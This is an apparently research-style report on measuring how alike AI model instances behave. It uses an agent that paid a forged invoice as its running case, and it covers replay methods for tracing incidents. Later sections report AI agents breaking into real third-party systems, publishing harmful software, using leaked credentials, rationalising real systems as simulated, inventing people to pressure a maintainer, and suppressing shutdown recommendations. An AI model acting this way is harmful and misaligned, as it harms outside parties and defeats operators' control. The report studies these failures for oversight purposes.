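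So an internal distance, like any other, needs to be checked for whether it predicts payments. It is also the hardest distance to obtain, since the firm needs the weights or the developer's help. Instances can also be far apart internally without any difference in their output. Qiao and colleagues point out that models' outputs may become more alike while their internal representations remain distinct.

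### Predictive loss

The firm could skip the question of what makes instances similar and ask how well one instance's record predicts another's behaviour. The predictive loss from using A's record for B is

(average error when A's record predicts B) − (average error when B's own record predicts B)

The firm measures both errors on runs of B that it left out of the records. A standard measure of error is the logarithmic loss, which is −ln *q* when the prediction gave probability *q* to what happened.

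Suppose the firm estimates from A's record that 1% of forged emails lead to payment and from B's record that 10% do, and B's true rate is 10%. Predicting B's behavior from A's record gives an average loss of −0.1 ln 0.01 − 0.9 ln 0.99, or 0.47 nats, while predicting it from B's own record gives 0.325. The predictive loss is the difference, about 0.14 nats. Here it equals the KL divergence from B to A, but the predictive loss can also take account of what the firm knows about how the two instances are related. If the firm knows that B always pays ten times as often as A, it can multiply A's rate by ten, and the predictive loss falls to zero.

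Smolin and Wilder compared predictions of a model's answers made from the same stretch of reasoning with predictions made from a different one. This method needs only outputs and measures what the firm wants to know, so it is usually the best choice when the firm can collect enough of the right runs.

The probability that an instance will pay a forged invoice is hard to estimate, because records of ordinary invoices are little help in predicting how it handles forgeries. Short records also mislead. If A has refused all of its first 20 forgeries, a forecast equal to its observed payment rate gives payment a probability of zero, and the loss becomes infinite the first time B pays one. Starting from a prior such as Beta(0.1, 9.9) keeps the loss finite, because the forecast after those 20 refusals is still about 0.3%.

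### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

Companies often reach a model through an interface run by someone else, and the provider may change what it serves without telling them. If the change affects some of a company's instances, the company can't assume that they all share weights. It can look for such a change with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same distribution.

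*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied such tests to language models. It compared replies to the same prompts from a provider and from a trusted copy of the model, estimating the MMD with a kernel that counted matching tokens. To judge whether the MMD is large, one can pool the replies, shuffle them at random into two new groups and recalculate it, many times. If the real MMD exceeds at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the test rejects the hypothesis that the two sources are the same.

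The test used an average of ten replies to each of about 25 prompts. Across a range of alterations, it caught a typical one about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%). Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial interfaces for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found that the test's power stayed below 0.2 when a smaller model had been quantized, and that copies of one model from honest providers could show a large MMD because the providers ran them on different software. Other tests use more information. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that compares each reply with about a hundred from a trusted copy and checks whether its rank among them is random, as it should be if the models match. *Log Probability Tracking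 of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities of the first token only, so it works only if the provider reveals them.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder case, in which a provider sends only a tenth of requests to a cheaper model. Honest providers also differ in their choice of temperature, default prompt and repetition penalty. Mei and colleagues adjusted an MMD test and a rank test to tolerate these differences, and neither adjusted test detected the substitution in 200 requests.

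Their own method works in three steps:

1. It scores how surprising each reply is to a trusted copy of the claimed model.
2. It finds the single temperature that best accounts for the whole batch, which absorbs most of the harmless variation.
3. It counts the replies that remain extremely surprising and compares the count with what honest set-ups produce.

With 200 requests, this method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests, and it wrongly flagged ordinary honest interfaces at most 6.9% of the time. But on long replies, it caught one close relative, the previous release of the same model on its developer's own platform, at most 7% of the time. Counting odd replies still worked much better than comparing averages, for the same reason that the firm should count payments.

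Failing such a test proves only that the instances differ in some way. Two instances with different system prompts will fail any sensitive test given enough samples, even if the difference is harmless. Instances that differ may also pass because there were too few samples. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) deal with harmless differences by testing one named behaviour and allowing a tolerance. They scored replies for toxicity and set the strictest tolerance at 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 8B and the same model with different sampling settings. A version trained to refuse less was 0.076 away, twenty times as far.

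The test by Richter and colleagues works like a series of bets against the claim that the difference is within the tolerance. The bettor starts with a stake of 1, and if the claim is true, the expected stake never rises above 1. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the auditor can stop testing as soon as it does. They warn that the test is not designed for very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when it sees a secret phrase.

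### Estimating a distance

For the stolen $40,000, the firm could proceed as follows.

1. Name the behaviour. "Pays or changes bank details because of an email alone" is something two people can check and agree on. "Behaves similarly" is not. One of the researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed had a model write many stories with different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and asked, "Is that similar?"

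2. Choose the contexts. The firm might write 50 forged emails that vary in tone, urgency and quality, and put each into both clients' real set-ups. It should report results for each kind of email as well as the average, so that one disastrous kind doesn't disappear.

3. Sample both instances. Twenty fresh runs on each email give 1,000 runs per instance. Suppose A's client turns out to be more exposed than the first email suggested, and A pays in 60 runs and B in 20. The rates are 6% and 2%, so the distance for this behaviour is 4 percentage points.

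4. Put an interval around the estimate. If all 1,000 runs were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would be about 2.3 to 5.7 points. But runs on one email tend to go the same way. If the intraclass correlation within emails is 0.1, the effective sample size (the number of independent runs that these are worth) is 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 345, for each instance's rate. To get an honest interval for the gap, the firm can calculate the gap for each email, redraw the 50 emails at random many times with repeats allowed, and take the middle 95% of the average gaps.

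5. Compare the result with one instance's distance from itself. Two batches of 1,000 independent runs from an instance that pays 4% of the time would differ by about 0.7 points on average, purely by chance. With embeddings or CAPA this step is essential, because even identical instances can look far apart on those measures.

6. Check that the distance predicts behaviour on new emails. The firm could calculate distances among many instances on 30 of the emails and see whether the closest ones also behave most alike on the other 20. If a cheap measure such as difference in set-up does as well as an expensive one, the firm should use the cheap one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) applies a similar standard to a new distance based on how well text compresses. The new distance had a correlation of 0.789 with ordinary distance in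 meaning, so the paper asks whether it still helps to predict shared failures when distance in meaning stays fixed.

To learn how much a payment in one context should raise its estimate for another, the firm would have to repeat the last check on several models, or on several versions of its own, because one model gives only one pair of rates. It could then see whether the correlation between the two contexts is higher when the distance between them is small.

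## How much instances of one model differ in practice

Researchers have measured how often instances with the same weights, instructions and task reach different results, and how much instances differ when they reason separately or have different system prompts. The firm can use these results to get a rough idea of which differences between its instances deserve attention. But they don't show how often another instance would pay the thief, because most of the tasks were harmless, such as repairing software or estimating a patient's risk of disease.

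### Repeated runs of the same task

The two runs that split at the 94th token while working on Django belong to a set of 60,000. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three coding models, each with two kinds of scaffolding, ten times on the same 500 software problems at each of two temperatures. The share of problems an agent solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its worst and best pass. Results on individual problems were much less predictable. In one set-up, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each problem, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so on 37.4% of the problems some attempts succeeded and others failed.

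The overall score stays fairly steady because good and bad luck mostly cancel out over 500 problems. The firm might likewise see nearly the same number of mistaken payments every month and still be unable to predict which instances will make them.

A similar gap appears in agents that operate a computer as a person would. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that Agent S3, running on GPT-5, completed about 78% of its tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten.

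Intraclass correlation can help predict one instance's result from another's. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, gave agents the same questions 64 times each. A high correlation here means that repeated runs tend to agree on each question. On the hardest questions in GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time, with a correlation of 0.304, and GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time, with a correlation of 0.629. If *m* is the success rate and ρ the correlation, seeing one instance succeed on a question of unknown difficulty raises the chance that another will succeed on it from *m* to *m* + (1 − *m*)ρ. That is a rise from 7% to 35% for GPT-4o, and from 44% to 79% for GPT-5. A low correlation doesn't always mean that an agent is erratic, since the correlation would be zero if all the questions were equally hard for the agent.

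Refusals of harmful requests vary too. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 such requests to four small models (7 to 12 billion parameters) and had another model label each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. At a temperature of 1, between 13% and 24% of requests received different labels across five runs, depending on the model. These requests were mostly borderline. By Larsen's measure, 89% of the requests about copyright were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. A skilled forger tries to make an email look like an ordinary request, so it is probably a borderline case.

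### Settings that should remove chance

Larsen found that even at a temperature of zero, 5% to 12% of requests received different labels across five runs, though some of these changes were errors by the labelling model.

Other differences probably came from rounding, which may also have made the two Django runs diverge. Because computers round, the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A busy server processes requests in larger batches than a quiet one, which can change the order of its additions. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the outputs of commercial interfaces vary even at a temperature of zero. The lab sent 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different replies, according to the blog post *the hidden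 math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. All the replies matched for the first 102 tokens.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero mainly delayed the point at which runs diverged. With DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference between two runs moved from the 5th token to the 56th, but the model's overall scores varied about as much as before. With the simpler scaffolding, the model also solved fewer problems at zero (20.4%) than at its recommended temperature (31.4%). Two instances that differ only in temperature can therefore have quite different propensities.

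Rounding affects a model's choice of token most when the model is uncertain. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, repeatedly ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters alongside varying other requests. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. If a model is almost certain to refuse by the time it reaches the decisive token, rounding will rarely change that choice. But a long run passes through many uncertain tokens first, and a different choice at any of them changes the context in which the model makes the later decision.

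LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for SGLang, a program that runs language models, that gives the same output every time, with an average slowdown of about 34%. It also works above a temperature of zero, because the user can fix the random draws for each request. The firm could use this mode to reproduce the theft exactly, but repeating one draw a thousand times wouldn't show how often other draws lead to payment. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that runs of a business process don't need to be identical, as long as they don't differ in a way that affects the process. For the firm, the difference that matters is whether the money goes out.

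### Separate reasoning about the same case

Smolin and Wilder measured how much of the difference between instances comes from the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They chose 30 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players in the party game Werewolf who might secretly be werewolves, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, they took two steps:

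1. They asked the model five separate times to reason about how likely the outcome was, without asking it to settle on a number.
2. They continued from each of the five stretches of reasoning five times, now asking for a probability.

This produced 25 answers per case, or 750 per domain, from each of two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. If the reasoning had already ended in a number, the later answers might have repeated it.

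The intraclass correlation was typically about 0.5. Its groups are the branches within a single case, so it excludes differences between patients. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for one patient came from which stretch of reasoning it was continuing, and the other half came from random sampling afterwards. In a hypothetical example, five stretches might lead to average estimates of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, with the answers after each stretch scattered by about 8 percentage points around that stretch's average.

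Smolin and Wilder then tested whether one branch could predict another. They sampled 20 stretches of reasoning per case and, after each, asked for three estimates of how likely the outcome was and 13 decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet at given odds. They inferred a single degree of belief from the estimates and used it to predict the decisions, then inferred one from the decisions and used it to predict the estimates. They repeated the test using evidence from one branch to predict the answers in another branch of the same case.

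The predictions were scored by how often they put two cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. Predictions based on evidence from another branch usually beat guessing but were generally less accurate than those based on evidence from the same branch. The weights and the facts of the case therefore carry over to a new instance, but a conclusion that one instance reached through its own reasoning carries over less well.

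Suppose the instance that paid the thief had first written, "This sender has emailed us for years, so the request is probably genuine." A copy forked after that sentence would act much as the instance would if it were run again from that point. The firm's other instances are more like separate branches, because they would have to reason about such an email from scratch. They also have different clients, which this experiment doesn't cover.

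### How many independent answers 25 are worth

Branching affects how much the firm can learn from a test. Suppose it wants the average answer for one case and has five branches with five answers each. Set the total variance of a single answer at 1, and let half of it lie between branches and half within them. The between-branch half averages out over only 5 branches, while the within-branch half averages out over all 25 answers. The variance of the overall average is

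0.5/5 + 0.5/25 = 0.12

An average of *n* independent answers would have a variance of 1/*n*. Setting 1/*n* equal to 0.12 gives an *n* of about 8.3, so averaging the 25 answers reduces variance about as much as averaging eight independent ones.

If all 25 answers followed a single stretch of reasoning, they would count as about 1.9 independent answers, and if each followed its own stretch, they would count as the full 25. With only five branches, the total can never exceed 10, however many answers the firm adds to each. Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion about questions and repeated attempts. When most of the variation lies between questions, 100 questions with four attempts each give a more precise average than 10 questions with 40 attempts each, although both take 400 runs. In their example, the standard error is 68% lower.

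If the firm saw no payments in 25 independent runs on one forged email, it could be 95% confident that the model's propensity to pay was below about 11%. If the runs gave only as much information as 8.3 independent ones, that limit would rise to roughly 30%. The firm should therefore start most of its test runs from the moment the email arrives, so that each run generates its own reasoning, even though this takes more computation than reusing some of the reasoning across runs.

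The correlation of 0.5 comes from probability estimates on harmless questions, and the correlation for payments could be higher or lower. If a model nearly always decides while reasoning and then simply carries out the decision, the correlation within branches would be close to 1, and repeated answers from one branch would add almost no information.

### System prompts and personas

The firm's instances share a system prompt apart from each client's details, but other companies use the same model with very different instructions. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how system prompts change a model's internal activity. They gave 17 models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 100 everyday questions under 20 different system prompts and under none. At each layer, they compared the activity with and without the prompt, using a similarity score that is 1 when the two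 patterns have the same structure. They counted a layer as changed if the score fell below 0.95.

Prompts that assigned a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, changed an average of 50.3% of layers in the 14 smaller models. Prompts about output format changed 44.5%, and those that confined the model to one subject changed 26.2%. Safety instructions changed 7.3%, slightly more than near-empty prompts (4.9%). The contrast held in larger models. In Llama 3.1 70B, personas changed 81.5% of layers and safety instructions 9.1%. Prompt length doesn't explain this, since the safety prompts were slightly longer than the persona prompts.

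Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply, and that this helps explain why attackers bypass the instructions so easily. Their evidence is that a simple classifier could identify the kind of prompt in use from any layer, and that the prompt "You have no restrictions" changed almost exactly the same layers as the safety prompts did, by similar amounts.

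A shallow change may still have a strong effect on behaviour. The questions were ordinary, so the models had little occasion to refuse, and a safety instruction had little chance to change their answers. The similarity score is also insensitive to small shifts, and earlier research found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the network's activity. A shift along that direction could make a model refuse instead of help while leaving the score near 1. Two prompts could also change the same layers in opposite directions, one towards refusing and one away from it.

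Usama and Chang compared replies by ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. By this measure, models whose layers changed more also wrote more varied replies across the 20 prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.761. But word overlap doesn't show whether two replies mean the same thing. "I have changed the bank details and sent the payment" and "I have not changed the bank details or sent the payment" score about 0.86 out of 1, although they report opposite actions. A refusal in French and the same refusal in English would score close to zero. The correlation is also across models, so it doesn't show that personas change a given model's conduct more than safety instructions do.

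*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) counted harmful actions in 11 settings where an AI agent could do something its operators would not want. In one, an assistant sorting a chief executive's messages could suppress a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. In another, a spam filter could mark a security alert about AI as spam. The study randomly varied 12 features of these settings and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, the most capable of which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

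Telling a model not to act in ways humans would disapprove of had one of the largest effects on conduct, as did telling it to act independently or to consult people. So the kinds of instructions that have little effect on Usama and Chang's measure can still change conduct substantially. The models and prompts were different, so this doesn't refute the internal measurements, but it is a good reason not to use them to rank prompts by risk.

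Unwanted actions also became more common when the agent was given a goal in its system prompt, or when its goals conflicted with those of the people it worked for. According to UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary from the government institute that ran the study, each factor changed the odds of an unwanted action by roughly 1.5 times, which would take a rate of 1% to about 1.5%, or a rate of 50% to 60%. Where the effect was clear, it went in the expected direction 92% of the time. Telling the agent that humans would review its actions had a clear effect less often, and the direction was less consistent.

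Some differences in set-up affected models in opposite ways. For example, adding material irrelevant to the task made unwanted actions more common in Anthropic's models and less common in Meta's, and it had almost no effect on Google's. Counting differences in set-up would give the same distance between instances in all three cases.

The factor of 1.5 is probably a better guide to real work than the rates themselves. Järviniemi and colleagues usually saw no unwanted actions in the first versions of their settings, and they revised the settings until some appeared. They tested the revisions on randomly chosen models and combinations of features to avoid exaggerating any one feature. Some models still said they recognised a test, and some of the conduct was mild. For instance, the recent Claude models often failed to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, but only when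 the agent's goals conflicted with other people's. Many had stopped to ask the user for clarification, which a cautious employee might also do.

The situation an instance faces can matter more than a 1.5-fold change from a prompt. *The Shadow Self* (2026) tested 21 agents and found that the riskiest tenth of scenarios accounted for about 37% of all risky actions, and the riskiest fifth for about 63%. Scenarios in the riskiest tenth therefore produced, on average, nearly four times as many risky actions as the average scenario. These scenarios tended to be risky for many models, so the firm should find out which other clients have received similar emails before worrying about small differences in their instructions.

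### The same model and other models

Replies from the same model are more alike than replies from different models, which are in turn more alike than replies from different people. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) collected 50 replies from each of 23 open models to 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages. They converted the replies into embeddings and scored how similar they were, with 1 meaning that two embeddings point in the same direction. Two replies from the same model scored 0.857 on average, two from different models 0.750, and two from different people 0.657. The score for different models is thus only about halfway down from the score for a single model to the score for different people.

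Schaeffer and colleagues give reasons for caution about such scores. They re-examined an earlier study of homogeneity by Jiang and colleagues and found that replies expressing different ideas often passed the threshold for convergence. Some of the effect remained, because the earlier study's pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the study's best-known example, in which metaphors about time reportedly fell into two groups, rivers and weavers. In 750 new replies from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Weavers came fourth, at 13.6%, behind sculptors and pickpockets. Some replies offered several comparisons. The models were repetitive, but time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

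Davey and colleagues partly answer this criticism by comparing models with people. They also checked their result without embeddings by counting shared four-character sequences. Replies from one model overlapped about twice as much as replies from different people, even when they cut every reply to 500 characters. But they reported the comparison between different models in only one embedding space, so the gap between 0.857 and 0.750 is less certain than the gap between models and people. Some of the smallest models also wrote gibberish in certain languages, which made their replies look more varied than they were.

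Asking for a single word also avoids the problem. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each, and counted exact matches. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the answers to "Pick a word". In an earlier trial with embeddings, ernie-4.5 had ranked as the most unusual model, mainly because of its wordiness and formatting. Its one-word answers were more conventional than most.

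When nearly every model names "oak" as a tree, knowing that two instances share weights barely helps predict that they will agree. It helps more when an answer is peculiar to one model. Claude Fable 5 named "mango" as a fruit in all eight runs, while most answers from the whole group were "apple", so another instance of Fable 5 would very probably say "mango" too.

The firm could apply this to the theft by giving the forged email to several companies' models. If they all pay about as often, the forgery exploits a weakness that many models share, and switching suppliers would not protect the firm's clients. If only the firm's model pays, the fault is more likely in its weights, and other firms that use the model should hear about it.

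### Sizes of the differences

Small models in the table are those with up to 12 billion parameters. The figures are in different units, so a larger number in one row does not mean a larger difference than in another.

| What differed | Size found | Models and tasks | Rests on small models? | Harmless tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | Mixed results on 37% of problems in five attempts | Bjarnason and colleagues: DeepSWE-preview on software repair | No | Yes |
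| Random draws | Mixed results on about 42% of tasks in ten attempts | *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*: Agent S3 with GPT-5 | No | Yes |
| Random draws | 23% to 70% of variation lay between repeated runs of one question | Mustahsan and colleagues: GPT-4o and GPT-5 on GAIA | No | Yes |
| Random draws at temperature 1 | 13% to 24% of requests changed label in five runs | Larsen: four models on harmful requests | Yes | No |
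| Computing irregularities at temperature 0 | 5% to 12% of requests changed label, partly through labelling errors | Larsen: the same models and requests | Yes | No |
| Stretch of reasoning | About half of the variation in estimates for one case | Smolin and Wilder: Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on forecasts and diagnoses | One of the two | Yes |
| Persona or safety prompt | 50% of layers changed for personas, 7% for safety | Usama and Chang: averages for 14 models on everyday questions | Almost entirely | Yes |
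| Goal in the system prompt | Odds of unwanted action changed about 1.5-fold | Järviniemi and colleagues: 23 models in 11 settings revised to elicit such actions | No | No |
| The model itself | Similarity of 0.750, against 0.857 within one model | Davey and colleagues: 23 open models on open-ended prompts | Partly | Yes |

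## Finding out by replay whether an incident came from the model or its circumstances

Measurements from other people's tasks can suggest where the firm should look, but they can't show why this instance paid this thief. To find out why, the firm can rerun the model from chosen points in the transcript, sometimes with a small change to the text, and count how often the model pays. Investigators call this replay or resampling.

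### The procedure

Suppose the transcript of the theft has 40 steps. The instance opens the forged email at step 12, decides to trust the sender at step 20, and sends the $40,000 at step 31. The firm could investigate as follows (the results are invented).

1. Define the act before looking at any replays. "Sends money to the new account within 20 steps" is a usable definition, and "gets fooled" is not. Changing the bank details without paying needs a category of its own.

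2. Replay the transcript unchanged from several points. Only the random draws differ between replays from one point, so the share that pays estimates the model's propensity there. If the model pays in 4 of 100 replays that start when the email arrives, and in 70 of 100 that start just after step 20, the reasoning between those points made the payment likely. Most other instances with the same email would not have reasoned that way.

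3. Edit one thing at a time. The firm might delete its instruction to update supplier details promptly and leave everything else alone. Any change in the rate then comes from that instruction. The firm should also try a harmless edit of similar length, because almost any change to the text can shift the rate a little.

4. Run the whole task afresh. A replay that starts halfway inherits whatever the instance had already done. Fresh runs show how often the model gets into that position at all.

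5. Give other models the same transcript. The context is now the same and the weights differ, so a difference in rates comes from the weights.

6. Report each rate with an interval. For 4 payments in 100 replays, the 95% interval is about 2% to 10%, and for 70 it is 60% to 78%, so the reasoning clearly mattered. If deleting the instruction cuts payments from 4 to 1 in 100, the firm can't be sure that the instruction mattered. It would need more than 400 replays of each version to detect a fall from 4% to 1% reliably.

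Replays can show which changes would have made the payment less likely, and the firm can act on those. They can't divide the cause into, say, 70% model and 30% email, because every payment needs both a model that will make it and an email requesting it.

### A model that stopped once

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other people's systems. All four happened during exercises that test hacking skill by asking a model to retrieve a secret from a practice network. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because someone had misconfigured the exercises. In July the company had described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. After replaying the transcripts, it concluded that the models' reasoning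 had been biased towards continuing.

In one incident, an unreleased research model's practice target shut down partway through the exercise, and the model went looking for it. The model decided that the internet it had reached was a replica, and it broke into a third party's system. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

Anyone who read only this transcript might conclude that the model stops once it understands what it is doing. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, for up to ten actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. The replays had the same weights and the same history as the original, so the original stop was mostly luck. (It doesn't count as an extra observation in the model's favour, since Anthropic chose that moment because the model had stopped there.)

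Anthropic then changed the text before replaying. In some versions it wrote the opening words of the model's next piece of reasoning.

| Change before the replay | Share of replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's name and details made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning opens with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning opens by saying the environment is simulated | 0% |
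| Reasoning opens by saying the environment is real | 100% |

The neutral opening is the control, so the last two rows are best compared with 14%, not with 5.5%. The model always stopped if its reasoning began with the right conclusion, but it seldom reached that conclusion on its own. When Anthropic replayed the earlier stretch in which the model had debated whether the internet was real, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was simulated.

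Circumstances mattered as well. In another version, the instructions included a command for abandoning a broken exercise without penalty. The model abandoned the task within four turns in every replay that started when the target disappeared, but within ten turns in only 40% of those that started from the later debate about the internet. Whoever designed the exercise could probably have prevented this incident by adding that command, without changing the model.

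### Instances drawn apart by their own histories

The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model spent much of its run trying to publish harmful software on a public repository, expecting its practice target to install the software from there. It succeeded, and 15 outside systems installed the software before the repository removed it within an hour. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real company's database. Throughout the run, the model's reasoning described the internet as simulated.

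To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that it was working on real systems, Anthropic showed each tool call result from the run, without the rest of the transcript, to a separate instance of the model. These instances judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. It had treated 72% as part of a simulation and had not addressed the question for the remaining 27%.

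The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic asked the separate instances a direct question and nobody had asked the original. But the original had called most of the results simulated, so not being asked explains only a small part of the difference. The original had the same weights and evidence as the separate instances, but it also had a plan that depended on the internet being fake and a long record of acting on that plan. Mythos 5 would have scored well on a test of whether it can recognise a real system, and that score would have been a badly misleading forecast of this run.

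The model's answers also changed within the run. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, at about the 70th action, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. This share fell to about 15% by the 250th action and was near zero when the model published the software, at about the 1,400th. It then rose to about 40% after a compaction, in which a summary replaces most of a long context to save space. Two instances forked from this run at different points would often have contradicted each other about the same situation.

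A reminder of the rules became less effective even faster. Anthropic inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, just before points at which Mythos 5 had done something harmful. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. The reminder was still in its context after three turns, so the difference was how much the model had done since. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

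If the firm tests a rule about bank details by placing it right before the forged email, it may overestimate how well the rule works for an instance that read it hours earlier. A rule in the system prompt may stay more effective than a reminder in the middle of a task, but the firm would have to test that on tasks of realistic length.

The model's statements about its situation were also a poor guide to its actions. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, Anthropic added evidence that the systems were real, such as genuine certificate details. The share of replays in which the model said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. A distance based on the instances' statements would put the replays with and without the added evidence far apart, even though the instances behaved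 alike. When a tool's output included a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route in every replay, but in 22% of them it still looked for a simulated way to publish the software.

A third incident looked similar but had a different cause. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part. Better evidence about what was real would not have helped, because when Anthropic added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the share of replays in which the model touched the company's systems fell only from 69% to 67%. A clear statement of what was allowed would have helped, since a notice that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, and in most of those replays the model only read data. A firm prohibition in a user message cut the share to zero.

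### Whether each decision to continue is independent

The 5.5% figure covers only ten actions, and the research model could have gone on for hundreds. How likely it was to stop eventually depends on whether its decisions to continue were independent, and Anthropic says it doesn't know.

If they were, each stretch of ten actions would bring a separate 5.5% chance of stopping. The chance that the model was still attacking after *n* stretches would be 0.945ⁿ, which is 57% after 100 actions and 6% after 500. Nearly every run would therefore end by itself, but at an unpredictable point.

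Now suppose that a tenth of the replays take a cautious turn early on and then have a 55% chance of stopping in each stretch, while the rest never stop. The chance of stopping in the first stretch is still 5.5%, but at most 10% of replays will ever stop, however long they last.

Anthropic could distinguish these cases with longer replays. If the decisions are independent, 5.5% of the replays that get through the first stretch should stop in the second, and 5.5% of the remainder in the third. If some replays are more cautious than others, the shares would fall to about 2.6% and then 1.2%, because the cautious ones drop out first. Momentum would produce a similar fall by making every replay less likely to stop as its record of attacking grew. To separate these two explanations, Anthropic could fork several new replays from the end of each surviving one and see whether some branches stop much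 more readily than others.

The results for Mythos 5 suggest that such decisions are correlated, because a few turns of activity weakened a reminder and the model's answers changed gradually over hundreds of actions. They also suggest that a compaction may sometimes interrupt the pattern.

The firm has the same problem with a persistent thief. If an instance has a 2% chance of paying each time it reads a forged email, and each decision is independent, fifty emails give the thief a 64% chance of success. The chance is lower if one refusal makes the next more likely, and it could be higher if each email makes the sender seem more familiar.

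### The same transcripts with other models

Anthropic also replayed the three transcripts with other models, including the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Each replay started just before a harmful decision and lasted one turn. The table gives the approximate share of replays in which the model did not go ahead.

| Transcript | The model that produced it | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
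| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | Just under 50% | 82% |

Opus 5 looks like the safest of these models if you read only the first transcript, but it seems as reckless as the research model if you read only the second. The effect of the weights depends on the situation, so one transcript can't show that a model is generally better or worse than another. Mythos 5.1 did well on all three, which is stronger evidence that it is generally better.

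The newer models were continuing a history that another model had written, and they had only one turn to object. Anthropic therefore also built simulated exercises in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and ran each model through them from the start. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5 would be about 76% to 88%, far above the other two rates. All three rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the model running the simulation was trying to draw out bad behaviour.

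Finished models differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show what in their training made the difference. Anthropic could make a better comparison, between versions of Mythos 5. It had trained one version with a few tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it was blocked, and another without them. It released the second, which its employees found more usable. After the incidents, it went back to a snapshot from midway through training and continued from there with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the snapshot averaged 5.2, the released Mythos 5 4.1, and the new branch 2.8.

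This comparison applies the edit-one-thing method to training instead of to a transcript. The two branches shared all their training up to the fork, so the difference between them is good evidence that the choice of training tasks contributed to the fault. But the evidence comes from only 12 simulated scenarios, and the comparison measures how the models reasoned rather than how often they did harm.

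### Nine runs out of 43

The UK's AI Security Institute had an incident of its own in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking exercises on two practice networks. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. In ten runs, a model took action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35.

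In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

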